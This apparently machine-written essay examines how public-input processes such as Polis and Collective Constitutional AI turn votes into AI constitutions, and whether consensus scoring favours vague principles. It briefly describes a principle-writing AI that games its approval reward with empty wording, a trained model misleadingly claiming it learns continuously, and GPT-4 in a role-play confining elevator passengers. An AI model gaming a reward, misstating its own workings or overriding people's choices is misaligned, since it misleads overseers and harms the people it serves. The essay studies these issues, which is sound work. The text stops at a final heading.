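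What people learn depends on the information that comes with the score. A student who sees support rise from 60 to 65 percent knows that a revision worked. A student who has heard a shop owner worry about wages also knows which problem to solve, and can propose a subsidy before trying vaguer wording. Polis participants get information somewhere in between. They can see which groups approve a statement and what else those groups support, but nobody can reply to explain an objection.

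The conditions would be strongest for an AI system trained to write principles for other AI models, with a bridging score as its only reward. It could make thousands of attempts and would not have to cite a source or help a reader with a particular post. Bakker and colleagues' system already chose among candidate statements by predicted approval. Training the writing model on the same signal would let it learn any wording that raises approval, including wording that says less.

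## What organizers do to statements before and after the vote

Writers control a statement's wording only until they submit it. The organizers then decide whether it goes to a vote, how it is worded, and what happens to it if it wins. They could make a rule vaguer at any of these points, regardless of what voters prefer. Collective Constitutional AI, by Huang and colleagues, documents these decisions in enough detail for readers to trace individual statements from submission to the finished constitution.

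### Seed statements, early votes and moderation

The researchers began with 21 seed statements. In trial runs without them, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. Seven seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution, and the researchers wrote the rest to cover a range of views. They tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including one that would put the needs of marginalized communities first and one that would protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

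Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because voters eventually had 275 statements to consider and only the earliest voters were more likely to see the seeds. Judging by the wording of the principles and the researchers' list of mergers, nine seeds still reached the constitution, five of them drawn from Anthropic's own constitution. Some of the nine would probably have got in without being seeded, since participants submitted close equivalents. None of the eight controversial seeds got in, although one principle about conspiracy theories resembles one of them.

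The seeds also showed participants what a statement should look like. Most are one general sentence with no example or exception, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." A participant who copied that form would write a broad rule before seeing how any statement had scored.

The researchers modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also gave every writer up to 30 examples to imitate, which could have spread a general style. A writer who had just read several statements about honesty might instead have looked for something more specific to add. Nobody has compared the wording of statements written with and without the rule.

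Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation left 275. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, but they don't say how many they removed for each reason. Some of the irrelevant statements were specific. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a demand for up-to-date knowledge of current events because a constitution can't supply it. The test was whether training on a principle could produce the behaviour, so it excluded these rules as impractical but would have let a platitude through.

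Where possible, the moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The new version reads better but protects only users. The original arguably also forbids the AI to write a lewd message for a user to send to a colleague.

### How many statements to keep

To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and found 95. Two people separately split the public statements into ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team then added statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until it had 95 ideas. Matching the length and density of Anthropic's constitution made it more likely that the existing training method would work.

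The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85 percent of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and 72 percent of the other agrees. The contested rule from the earlier examples, at 0.54, would fall well short. But the median statement scored 0.70, so nearly half of the statements were included. With that many places, a popular platitude could displace a more specific rule only near the cut-off.

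Selection by consensus removed two seed statements about the same conflict. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes one principle encouraging the common good and another respecting human autonomy, but neither establishes which takes priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

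They could have kept every statement and weighted each one by its score in training. A contested rule would then have had some influence instead of none. They chose a cut-off because it made the new constitution easier to compare with Anthropic's.

### Merging and rewording the winners

Participants often submitted the same idea in different words. Keeping every version would have given an idea more weight in training just because many people had thought of it. Three people therefore each merged similar statements independently, then agreed on a common version.

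Merging did not always weaken a rule. The team merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial", which is stricter. It also combined a statement about balance across the political spectrum with two broader ones. The result calls for balanced, objective information on "all sides of a situation". It covers more than politics, so it may rule out more responses, but it is also harder to apply. For example, someone who asks whether the moon landings were fake could claim that the hoax theory is one of the sides.

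The researchers then converted each statement to the "Choose the response that..." form. The effect varied, as these examples show.

| Submitted or seed statement | Resulting principle, in part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Never sexually harass" | "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | It now covers only users, and depends on how they see the response. |
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." | "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" | "Always" and "immediately" are gone. |
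| "The AI should only use factual, verifiable information." | "most grounded in facts" | "Only" and "verifiable" are gone. |
| "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." | least likely to give information "without high confidence" in it | The condition survives. |
| The AI should refuse to give advice on carrying out unlawful acts. | "Do NOT choose responses that give advice" on such acts | The prohibition survives. |

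The missing words in the second example matter if one response says at the start that it comes from an AI and the other says so at the end. The submitted statement favours the first response, but the principle favours neither. In the third example, merging removed "verifiable" but still required the AI to "only provide facts", and the later conversion removed "only".

The template also turns "never" into "least", because the comparing model has to pick one of two responses even if both break the rule. Only two of the 75 principles add "Do NOT choose". The comparative form can still change a model's behavior a lot over thousands of comparisons, so losing "never" matters less than losing a word like "immediately", which settled a particular question.

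Participants had voted on the original statements, not on the merged and converted ones. A merged principle therefore has no bridging score of its own, and the researchers could not have chosen its wording to raise one. They also aimed to change as little as possible to avoid biasing the result. The lost words look like side effects of tidying and of the template, especially since other definite wording was kept.

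### How GPT-4 turns popular answers into policy clauses

In the process that Konya and colleagues ran on Remesh, a language model did the first round of rewriting. It had four steps:

1. For each open-ended question, the software selected the answers with the highest max-min agreement.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 summarized the ideas in those answers. A further prompt gave it the summary, the answers and two model clauses, and asked it to write policy clauses.
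3. The software found the answer that best supported each clause. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied this rating by the answer's max-min agreement to get a justification score.
4. The facilitators reviewed the ranked list, typically 30 to 40 clauses, and kept 7 to 15 that were varied, coherent and well supported.

One participant in the vaccine dialogue said that when users clearly intend to base a health decision on what the AI tells them, it should give priority to reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 used this answer to write that the AI "should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies". This clause drops the condition about users' intent, so it applies to more users. It is more specific about sources, adding links and peer-reviewed studies that the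 participant had not mentioned, but it leaves out the advice to see a professional.

GPT-4 rated the implication at 0.8, and the answer had a max-min agreement of 0.6, so the justification score was 0.48. Like the bridging scores, this formula favors weaker clauses, because an answer that implies a clause also implies every weaker version of it. "The AI should care about the quality of its sources" would deserve a rating of 1, giving it a score of 0.6 and ranking it above the clause about links. One of the two model clauses in the prompt was also fairly general. It required the AI to keep its information "accurate, well-sourced, and contextually appropriate". The facilitators could correct for both problems by choosing more specific clauses, but the ranking gave them no reason to do so.

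Experts then supplied much of the missing detail. A draft on medical advice mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. After doctors pointed this out, the team added a ranking: guidelines from medical societies first, then meta-analyses, single randomized trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions. Under this ranking, the AI should follow a society's guideline over a single trial that contradicts it, a choice the original wording left open.

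A second group of participants commented on each revised policy, and about 1,000 more people voted on the final text. Between 75 and 81 percent supported each policy as a whole, and support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 percent. The clauses included a ban on generating material that looks like credible news about conflicts, and a rule to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when they disagree. A process that starts from high-scoring answers can therefore produce definite rules that most people accept, if the organizers add the detail and then ask people about it. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, the organizers made the last edits after the only vote.

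### Asking a language model for detail

An organizer who uses a language model can also influence how specific the statements are through the instructions. The generic lines about Bowling Green that Connor criticizes came from a request for new comments "likely to get consensus". Claude first sorted the residents' comments into topics and summarized them, then wrote the new comments from the summary. The summary listed subjects on which people agreed, such as traffic and public amenities, but not what they had agreed on, and it contained no names of streets or internet companies. The lines may therefore be vague because of the summary, the request for consensus, or both.

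In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) gave nearly the opposite instructions. Their system, PROSE, writes a list of statements that represents different sections of a population in proportion to their size. It finds people with similar opinions and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They instructed GPT-4o to take "a single, clear stance", not to list several viewpoints, and to make the level of detail "VERY HIGH". For the Bowling Green data, they also set a minimum length of eight words until the final stage. Since no statement has to win over opposing groups, there is less reason to leave out what divides them.

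The researchers had noticed that language models tend to give higher ratings to short, generic statements when predicting what a person would support. They corrected for this with a second rating, which measures how many of the person's own details the statement includes. Both ratings run from 1 to 6, and in the experiments they combined as follows:

predicted support = agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5

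A generic statement with an agreement rating of 6 and a specificity rating of 1 scores 6 − 1 = 5. A detailed statement with ratings of 5.5 and 4 scores 5.5 − 0.4 = 5.1, so it now wins. This is direct evidence that a measure of predicted approval can favour vague wording, and that organizers who notice can counteract it. However, the ratings come from a language model, and people may not favour vague wording in the same way.

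The instructions only partly worked. PROSE produced 19 statements from the comments of 41 Bowling Green participants. Some express a clear position, such as "BG needs traffic cameras to improve safety now." Others are vague, such as "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions." The list was limited to 164 words, or four per participant, which left hardly any room for detail. In another version, Boehmer and colleagues asked for five statements and removed the word limit. One of these was more detailed, but it bundled together calls for turn lanes, fewer traffic lights, no left turns on busy roads, cameras, better internet and an ice rink. Simulated participants rated the five-statement list lower, at 2.76 against 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, although having only five statements to represent everyone may explain part of the gap.

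### Testing draft rules on cases

Organizers can also let participants find out what a rule means before they vote on it. Kuo, Chen and colleagues built a web tool for this in *PolicyCraft* (2025). A participant who doubts a draft rule adds a concrete case and marks whether the rule allows it, forbids it or leaves it unclear. Everyone then votes on whether the case *should* be allowed, regardless of the rule. If the majority disagrees with the rule, or has a clear view on a case that the rule leaves unclear, the tool shows a message suggesting an edit to the rule.

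Students used the tool to write rules about generative AI for two university courses. One draft let them brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that the draft seemed to forbid but most of the group wanted to allow. After the message appeared, a third student revised the rule, and with further changes it won majority support. Without the case, people might have approved the draft while disagreeing about where an idea "ultimately" comes from.

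To test PolicyCraft, the researchers randomly assigned half of each class to use it. The other students used a version that let them write, edit and discuss rules but had no special features for cases. After two days of drafting, each group voted on its own rules. A rule counted as having majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of participants.

| Result | Class 1, without cases | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, without cases | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
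|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average division in the votes (0 = unanimous, 1 = even split) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In the second class, the two groups had almost the same number of successful rules, so the higher percentage comes mainly from fewer failures.

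The successful rules were also more specific. On programming, the group without cases agreed that students may use "specific AI tools" to fix coding errors, without naming any. The PolicyCraft group allowed AI to write a broad outline of a program but not a step-by-step one, and allowed it to add comments to finished code, which students then had to review. The PolicyCraft group still had more agreement, so specific wording does not always lose votes.

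A detailed rule could still fail. In the first class, the PolicyCraft group voted 13 to 4 against a requirement to submit chat logs. Its members evidently understood the rule and did not want it.

These were small groups of students on the same course, who can agree much more easily than a public split into opposing camps. The full version also had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cases from that of the assistants. Students who had not taken part showed no significant preference for either set of rules. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about what was allowed, and others found them too long to keep track of. Both instructors then condensed the rules themselves and asked the students for comments. When rules are detailed, organizers have more material to merge and more chances to remove what made the rules useful.

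### What organizers gain from broad agreement

Organizers have reasons to want high agreement, whatever the statements say. Huang and colleagues call broad consensus "crucial for the legitimacy and sustainability" of attempts to build public values into AI. They also calculated how divided the voters were on each statement:

polarization = 1 − | share who agree − share who disagree |

The median polarization score was 0.25, and the researchers argue that low polarization makes some groups less likely to reject the principles. But "The AI should be good" would score close to 0 if nearly everyone agreed with it. An organizer who wants to report a united public therefore benefits as much from empty statements as from real common ground. The researchers knew that a claim to speak for the public carries a lot of weight, and they cite this as a major reason for keeping their decisions as neutral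 as they could.

Critics of citizens' assemblies, where a small representative group discusses policy, describe a more intentional use of agreement. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, draws on work about "citizenwashing" and "simulated democracy", which holds that such assemblies often legitimize choices elites have made and neutralize dissent. A vague mandate would help with this, since officials could cite it as public support for almost anything. But the criticism is about assemblies, and it does not show that anyone who runs a Polis conversation chooses vague statements for this reason.

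Not every organizer finds a report of consensus useful. Connor corresponded with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city and gave up Polis after one trial. He saw "no substantive connections" between the statements Polis presented as consensus, and thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person. He was also concerned about data protection. Even precise statements can fail to add up to a plan, so his complaint about missing connections differs from the worry about vagueness. This is one organizer's experience, and most of Connor's study examines media coverage and public remarks by Polis's developers.

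Polis's developers encourage moderators to add statements during a conversation to check whether they have understood an emerging agreement. This lets organizers write statements aimed at consensus. In a New Zealand conversation about biodiversity, moderators proposed that people should "recognise and value our indigenous ecosystems" and that the system needs "more collaborative decision-making". Both statements are close to bland. But a moderator might reasonably test an agreement by starting with its broadest form, and nothing indicates that these moderators were copying vague statements they had seen score well.

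The developers' experiment with Claude comes closer to a learned preference. They observed that its statements had the tone and style typical of consensus statements in real conversations, but they did not discuss whether a local government could act on them. They apparently expected consensus to sound like this. Yet the best-supported statements from Bowling Green residents were mostly concrete, and in the official report on the residents' 2018 conversation, the organizers passed on the complaints about particular traffic problems and about cable and internet prices without turning them into general goals.

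Showing that organizers learned to favour vague wording would require evidence that they changed their methods in that direction after seeing the scores. The documented changes mostly go the other way. Boehmer and colleagues added a rating for detail when they saw generic statements doing too well, and Konya and colleagues brought in experts partly to remove ambiguities. These researchers published their methods and had reason to care about the quality of the result. A company or ministry that mainly wants to announce public support may behave differently and is less likely to leave a record. After their project, Huang and colleagues recommended showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, collecting principles at several levels of detail, and asking people to judge particular cases.

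## Whether the resulting principles still guide a model

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote and voted on rules without seeing examples of how a model behaves. Their list of 75 principles is a fair test of the claim that broadly approved principles give a model no guidance. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the list next to the 58 principles that the company wrote itself and published in 2023.

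### What the 75 principles settle

A principle guides training if it favours one response over another, so a simple way to test it is to apply it to a pair of responses. The pairs below are invented.

| Principle, in part | Pair of responses | What the wording favours |
|---|---|---|
| "has the most good qualities" | One praises a weak short story, and the other explains its faults. | Neither |
| "asks for additional clarification from the user if unsure" | A user wants flight times but gives no date. One response guesses the date, and the other asks for it. | Asking |
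| "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities" | A blind user asks about a chart. One response refers to "the red line", and the other describes the trend in words. | Describing the trend |
| "most acknowledges more than one correct answer" | A pupil asks what 7 × 8 is. One response says 56, and the other adds that people may see it differently. | The worse response |
| "least scary" | A user asks for a ghost story. One response is frightening, and the other is tame. | The tame story, which the user did not want |

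"Most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" give a model no more guidance than "good qualities" does. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) single out these two phrases as too vague to act on. A few principles are specific. One favours responses that resist users who claim that the model is in "training mode", and another favours pointing users to other sources of information. Most of the list falls between these extremes. "Least toxic" and "most respectful", for example, rule out plain insults but leave the hard cases open.

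An empty principle still affects training, because the comparing model has to pick one of the two responses. If the instruction is to choose the "most worthwhile" one, the model picks whichever it would have picked without the instruction, and that choice becomes training data like any other. If training draws each principle equally often, the three emptiest are used in 4 percent of the comparisons, where the result depends on the comparing model's own standard even though the public approved the principle's wording.

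### Where the vagueness came from

The bridging score can explain only part of the vagueness, because nearly half of the statements passed the cut-off. Suppose that 20 of 100 statements are vague and the organizers keep 48. Even if they keep every vague statement, only 20 of the 48, or 42 percent, are vague. For half of the final list to be vague, at least 24 of the original 100 would have to be vague. Merging similar statements changes these proportions somewhat, but the score still can't make the list mostly vague if few of the original statements were.

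The selection removed statements that people disagreed about. Several of the failed statements that Huang and colleagues list are definite: the AI should not give advice, should be an ordained minister, or should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A seed statement against posing as an official source of medical or legal advice also failed. The two statements about individual liberty and the common good failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. If a landowner asked whether to let a public footpath cross a field, either statement would have settled which consideration the model should put first, and nothing in the final list does. Definite rules that hardly anyone opposed, such as the one about clarifying questions, passed.

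Anthropic's own list shows that a constitution can be vague without a public vote. One of its principles includes the phrase "less harmful and more acceptable behavior", which is barely more informative than the public's "most acceptable". Others refer to what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say, or to the response that is most "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anthropic estimates that its list and the public's share about half of their concepts.

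The company's list does contain more rules about particular faults of chatbots. Its rules bar the model from implying that it has a body or a place of birth and from giving medical advice, but allow general questions about biology and medicine. None of the 75 public principles includes an explicit exception like this.

This difference may come more from people's experience with a model than from scoring. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) distinguishes general principles, which people form from what they expect or fear of AI, from contextual ones, which arise from using a model. The study compared what people wrote in a survey about their values for AI with the reasons other people gave for preferring one actual response to another. Tone came up in 25.5 percent of the survey answers and 3.6 percent of the reasons, and fairness in 11.5 percent and 0.7 percent.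 Directness was more common in the reasons (14.2 percent) than in the survey answers (8.3 percent). Like the survey respondents, participants in Collective Constitutional AI were not comparing actual responses, so they would probably have written general rules under any voting method.

### What training on the public list changed

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the public principles by training two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public principles and the other with Anthropic's. Both models had the same earlier training, human feedback on helpfulness, number of training steps and random seeds.

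| Measure | Public list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The only statistically significant difference here, a lead of 22 Elo points, is small. It means that raters preferred that model in about 53 percent of comparisons.

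The clearest change was in social bias, which the researchers measured with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which one is forgetful, when the text gives no way to know. The model trained on the public list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including age, religion, nationality and disability.

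It also matched Americans' answers to political survey questions slightly less closely. On OpinionQA, a benchmark built from opinion polls, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, which they trace to the principles about impartiality.

Yet on contentious questions of fact the same model was more forthcoming. The researchers published examples of how the two models responded:

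| Request | Model trained on the public list | Model trained on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the moon landing was fake | Says no and gives reasons | Says it has no view |
| Whether climate change is real | Disclaims any judgment, then reports an overwhelming consensus that it is | Disclaims any judgment |
| Whether to ban dogfights to the death | Says yes, because they are cruel | Declines to advise |
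| A very scary story about death | Declines | Tells one |
| Whether it can learn new things | Says that it learns continuously | Says that its knowledge comes from its initial training |

The answer about the moon landing is reassuring because the model did not treat the hoax theory as one of the "sides" it should present. The refusal to tell a scary story exactly fits the principle "least scary". This very short rule had a definite effect, but quite possibly one that the people who approved it would reject. The boast about learning fits the principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it is misleading about how the model works.

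These examples show that the lists can produce different behaviour, but not how often, because two of the researchers read both lists and wrote prompts to bring out the differences. Huang and colleagues can also be generous in interpreting the results. They asked the model trained on the public list whether it agreed with the principle of giving only information it was highly confident in. It said that accuracy mattered, then objected that withholding less certain information could limit transparency, and they count this as agreement.

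### Evidence about individual principles

Comparing two whole lists cannot show which principles caused a difference between the models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain why bias about disability fell by more than most. But bias also fell on the other eight dimensions, and several principles oppose discrimination in general. The principle about disability would be used to decide only about one comparison in 75, and most of those would have nothing to do with disability. Isolating its effect would require training another model without it, as well as several models per list to measure how much runs on the same list differ. The researchers say they did not measure whether the model follows each principle.

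In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested individual principles. They trained models on a constitution, then gave them pairs of responses and checked whether the models preferred the response that a given principle favours. The models did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do. This is a problem for the public list, because more than half of its principles encourage a quality rather than discourage a fault. However, the experiment was about safety and used a selection of Anthropic's principles, so a model trained on the public list might behave differently.

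Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that a short list of principles can work about as well as a long one. They used a statistical method to group related principles and remove redundant ones, which reduced Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. The resulting model still performed strongly on safety tests and kept its reasoning and mathematics abilities. If 43 principles can be removed without a visible loss in performance, good results for a whole constitution do not prove that each principle in it matters.

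Similar benchmark scores don't prove that principles are useless either. Bell and colleagues trained a model on each of two ten-principle lists. A language model inferred one list from people's choices between responses. The other list combined principles from people's written reasons for such choices with principles from their general statements about AI. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, at 62.1 and 62.4 percent, and similarly on BBQ. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on inferred principles made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of its responses, against 11 percent for the other. The researchers classified the responses themselves, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

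Judging principles one at a time can mislead people as well. Of 51 participants who saw both of Bell and colleagues' lists, 41 preferred the one that drew on reasons and general values. Another 50 participants rated single principles without seeing the complete lists and showed no clear preference for principles from either. People on Polis also vote on single statements, and nobody votes on what the finished list covers or omits.

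### How interpreters fill the gaps

One of the public principles borrows from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and favours the response least likely to hurt people, either directly or by failing to act. Researchers tested Asimov's laws by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to play a robot that operates an elevator. A passenger mentioned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to keep the couple inside for their own safety. Later, when told that time had passed, it let them out because continued confinement might do more harm than good. The same laws supported both decisions.

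In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on the interpreter. They compared several ways of applying constitutions of 30 principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between responses. One way is to give a language model the whole list and ask which of two responses is better. Another is to ask for a verdict on each principle separately (response A, response B or not applicable) and let the majority decide.

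These two methods chose the same response 73.4 percent of the time, about midway between the 50 percent expected by chance and complete agreement. They disagree because a list of principles has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. A language model that reads the whole list can give some principles more weight than others, while the majority rule weights them all equally.

Clifford and colleagues then rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4 percent. The majority rule's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 60.7 to 64.6 percent, while the language model's rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent. The language model had presumably been making up for unclear wording by using preferences the text didn't state.

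The 73 percent figure does not carry over directly to Collective Constitutional AI, where the comparing model sees only one principle at a time. Conflicts between principles average out over many comparisons, so the balance depends partly on how many principles point each way. A different result from the same research is closer to the public constitution's case. When two language models both judged that a single principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73 percent of the time. One model asked twice gave the same answer about 81 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore inconsistency that a single model also shows, and the rest came from the models reading the principle differently.

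Recent models apply a constitution reliably when its text settles the question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the answers to 240 multiple-choice questions followed from a constitution by giving the text to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which chose the intended answer 98.3 percent of the time. Models can also recognize the ethical theory behind a broadly worded constitution. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated unlabeled constitutions based on different ethical theories, and both matched the texts to the right theories. But recognizing that a text is consequentialist is easier than deciding what it requires in a hard case, and the multiple-choice questions had answers that the constitution determined. A more capable model would get no more guidance from a phrase like "most worthwhile".

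### Reducing disagreement, and what it can cost

He and colleagues measured disagreement on Anthropic's own rules. They turned 56 of the company's principles into statements such as "Your response must respect everyone's privacy", and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied. Their measure is entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and rises as they split:

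entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p is the share of judges who say the response complies, and q is the share who say it doesn't. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed on two rules in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of those two rules requires a response to recognize a right to universal equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The public constitution contains almost the same principle, which began as a seed statement drawn from Anthropic's list.

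Some of this disagreement probably has little to do with equality. If a response fixes a spreadsheet formula, one judge may say it complies because it discriminates against nobody, while another may say it fails because it never mentions equality. The comparative form used in training avoids the question of compliance, but it gives the comparing model no basis for choosing between two spreadsheet formulas.

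He and colleagues reduced the disagreement in two ways. In one experiment, they gave all five judges the same method for interpreting a rule, such as sticking to its narrow wording or following its broader purpose. They adapted 12 methods from those that courts use and tried them on five rules. Judges without a shared method had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on every rule, although some methods helped with one rule and not another.

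In the other experiment, the researchers rewrote the rules. One language model proposed revisions, and another applied each revision using all 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers kept the revisions that produced the most agreement across the 12 methods, then tested them on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original: the response must... | Entropy | Revised: the response must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
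| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
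| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

Most of seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these versions. Yet three of the revisions turn a duty to support something into a ban on violating it. The rules have become clearer partly by forbidding less, so the spreadsheet response now passes easily, as does nearly any ordinary response.

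An organizer who rewarded low entropy alone would therefore recreate the problem with bridging scores. A rule that every judge reads as permitting everything has an entropy of 0, just as a statement that nobody opposes has the highest bridging score. In one version of their method, He and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing large changes to the wording, though replacing "respect" with "not infringe upon" is a small change in wording. They also acknowledge that agreement among judges does not guarantee that the rule still means what its authors intended. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal issue in which their work appeared, leaves open how to refine rules without settling for consistency alone.

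### The case for general rules

The best-known defense of general rules comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) explains how people with deep moral disagreements can still share a legal system. They often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. They can also agree on a general principle, such as that murder is wrong, while disagreeing about whether abortion is murder. Sunstein argued that agreement on such abstractions helps make constitutions possible. On this view, public approval of "the AI should be fair" is useful even though people will later argue about what fairness requires, because without the abstraction they might have no shared document to argue about.

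Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular results, however, which supports a different way of consulting the public, by asking about particular cases. Voters with opposed views of free speech might all accept the same response to a particular request. The students in Kuo and colleagues' study voted on cases in roughly this way and ended up with more specific rules.

General wording also lets a rule apply to situations its writers did not foresee. Dong and colleagues point out that flexible laws can accommodate new technology and let judges and agencies treat different cases differently. "Choose the response that least invades privacy" could still apply to a model that controls a camera, while a list of private details a chatbot may not print would not. This defence does little for the principles that seem emptiest, because "most acceptable" gives no more guidance in a new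 situation than in an old one.

He and colleagues accept the value of flexibility but argue that it depends on institutions. When a legislature passes a vague law, agencies write detailed regulations, courts decide disputes, precedents bind later judges, and records of the debate show what lawmakers meant. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to follow. Constitutional AI has no equivalents. Huang and colleagues published the original statements and votes, which could serve as a record of what people meant, but the training method does not show them to the model that compares responses.

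The strongest evidence for general rules comes from training experiments. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single instruction, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long constitution. They had a language model compare pairs of responses using only this instruction, then trained an assistant on the results. People who tested the assistant found it almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. It was also less likely to express a desire for power or survival, although the instruction mentions neither.

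This result shows that a model can learn from a broad principle, but only the largest models generalized well from the single instruction. Specific principles were slightly better at discouraging the traits they named, and they gave finer control over particular harms. Both assistants also learned helpfulness from human feedback, so the single instruction was not the only influence on their behavior. More recent work is consistent with this. Kyrychenko and colleagues' 15 principles were enough for safety, and Bell and colleagues' better-behaved model learned half of its ten principles from people's general statements. But both studies measured mainly whether the model avoided harm, on which people and models largely agree. Nobody has shown that a broad principle can lead a model to the public's preferred answer on a question that divides the public.

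### Who decides the details

Kundu and colleagues say the main drawback of their short constitution is that it leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose reasoning people cannot inspect. In Collective Constitutional AI, the comparing model interpreted every vague principle, and the company that trained it chose which model to use. That choice matters because He and colleagues found that the five models they tested usually read rules broadly, but to different degrees and with exceptions for particular rules. Two developers could therefore train on the same public list of principles and get different assistants.

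The principles on objectivity, for example, require only that responses be "unbiased and objective", "grounded in facts" and open to all sides. They don't specify which questions are factual and which are political. The model trained on the public list endorsed the scientific consensus on the moon landing and more often declined to take sides on political questions. Many people would draw the line in the same place, but the participants never voted on where it should be.

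The researchers also had much of the power. *Governing AI through character* observes that participants proposed and ranked claims, while researchers defined the forum, set the rules for combining votes and decided how to put the result into practice. Public involvement changed what went into the process but not who had authority over it. This would be true even if the principles were precise, but vague principles leave more for the people in charge to decide.

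One remedy is to check that statements are clear before anyone votes. Dong and colleagues describe Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point on a question that left voters unsure what a "Yes" would authorize. Canada later gave its House of Commons the power to judge whether the question in such a referendum is clear enough. The moderators of Collective Constitutional AI removed statements that nobody could understand, but no one was assigned to ask what an understandable statement would require of a model.

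Another approach is to write down which principle prevails when two conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes higher-ranking principles that a model would use when special circumstances call for them. The proposal relies on capable models to apply these principles in context, though the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows the best way to build them into training. The public would still have to agree on the ranking, and the opinion groups disagreed over whether liberty or the common good should come first.

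Organizers could also collect reasons. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". People preferred a long reply asking what the words meant to a short one asking the user to state the concern in English. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that they wanted more detail, but they wrote that they found the short reply snarky and dismissive. A vote for "AI should be respectful" is also ambiguous, since one voter may be thinking of insults and another of condescension. Polis and the Collective Constitutional AI method record votes but not the reasons for them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains the reasons for its priorities, which gives the models more guidance in cases the text does not cover, but those reasons come from the company rather than the public.

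## How drift could be measured over time

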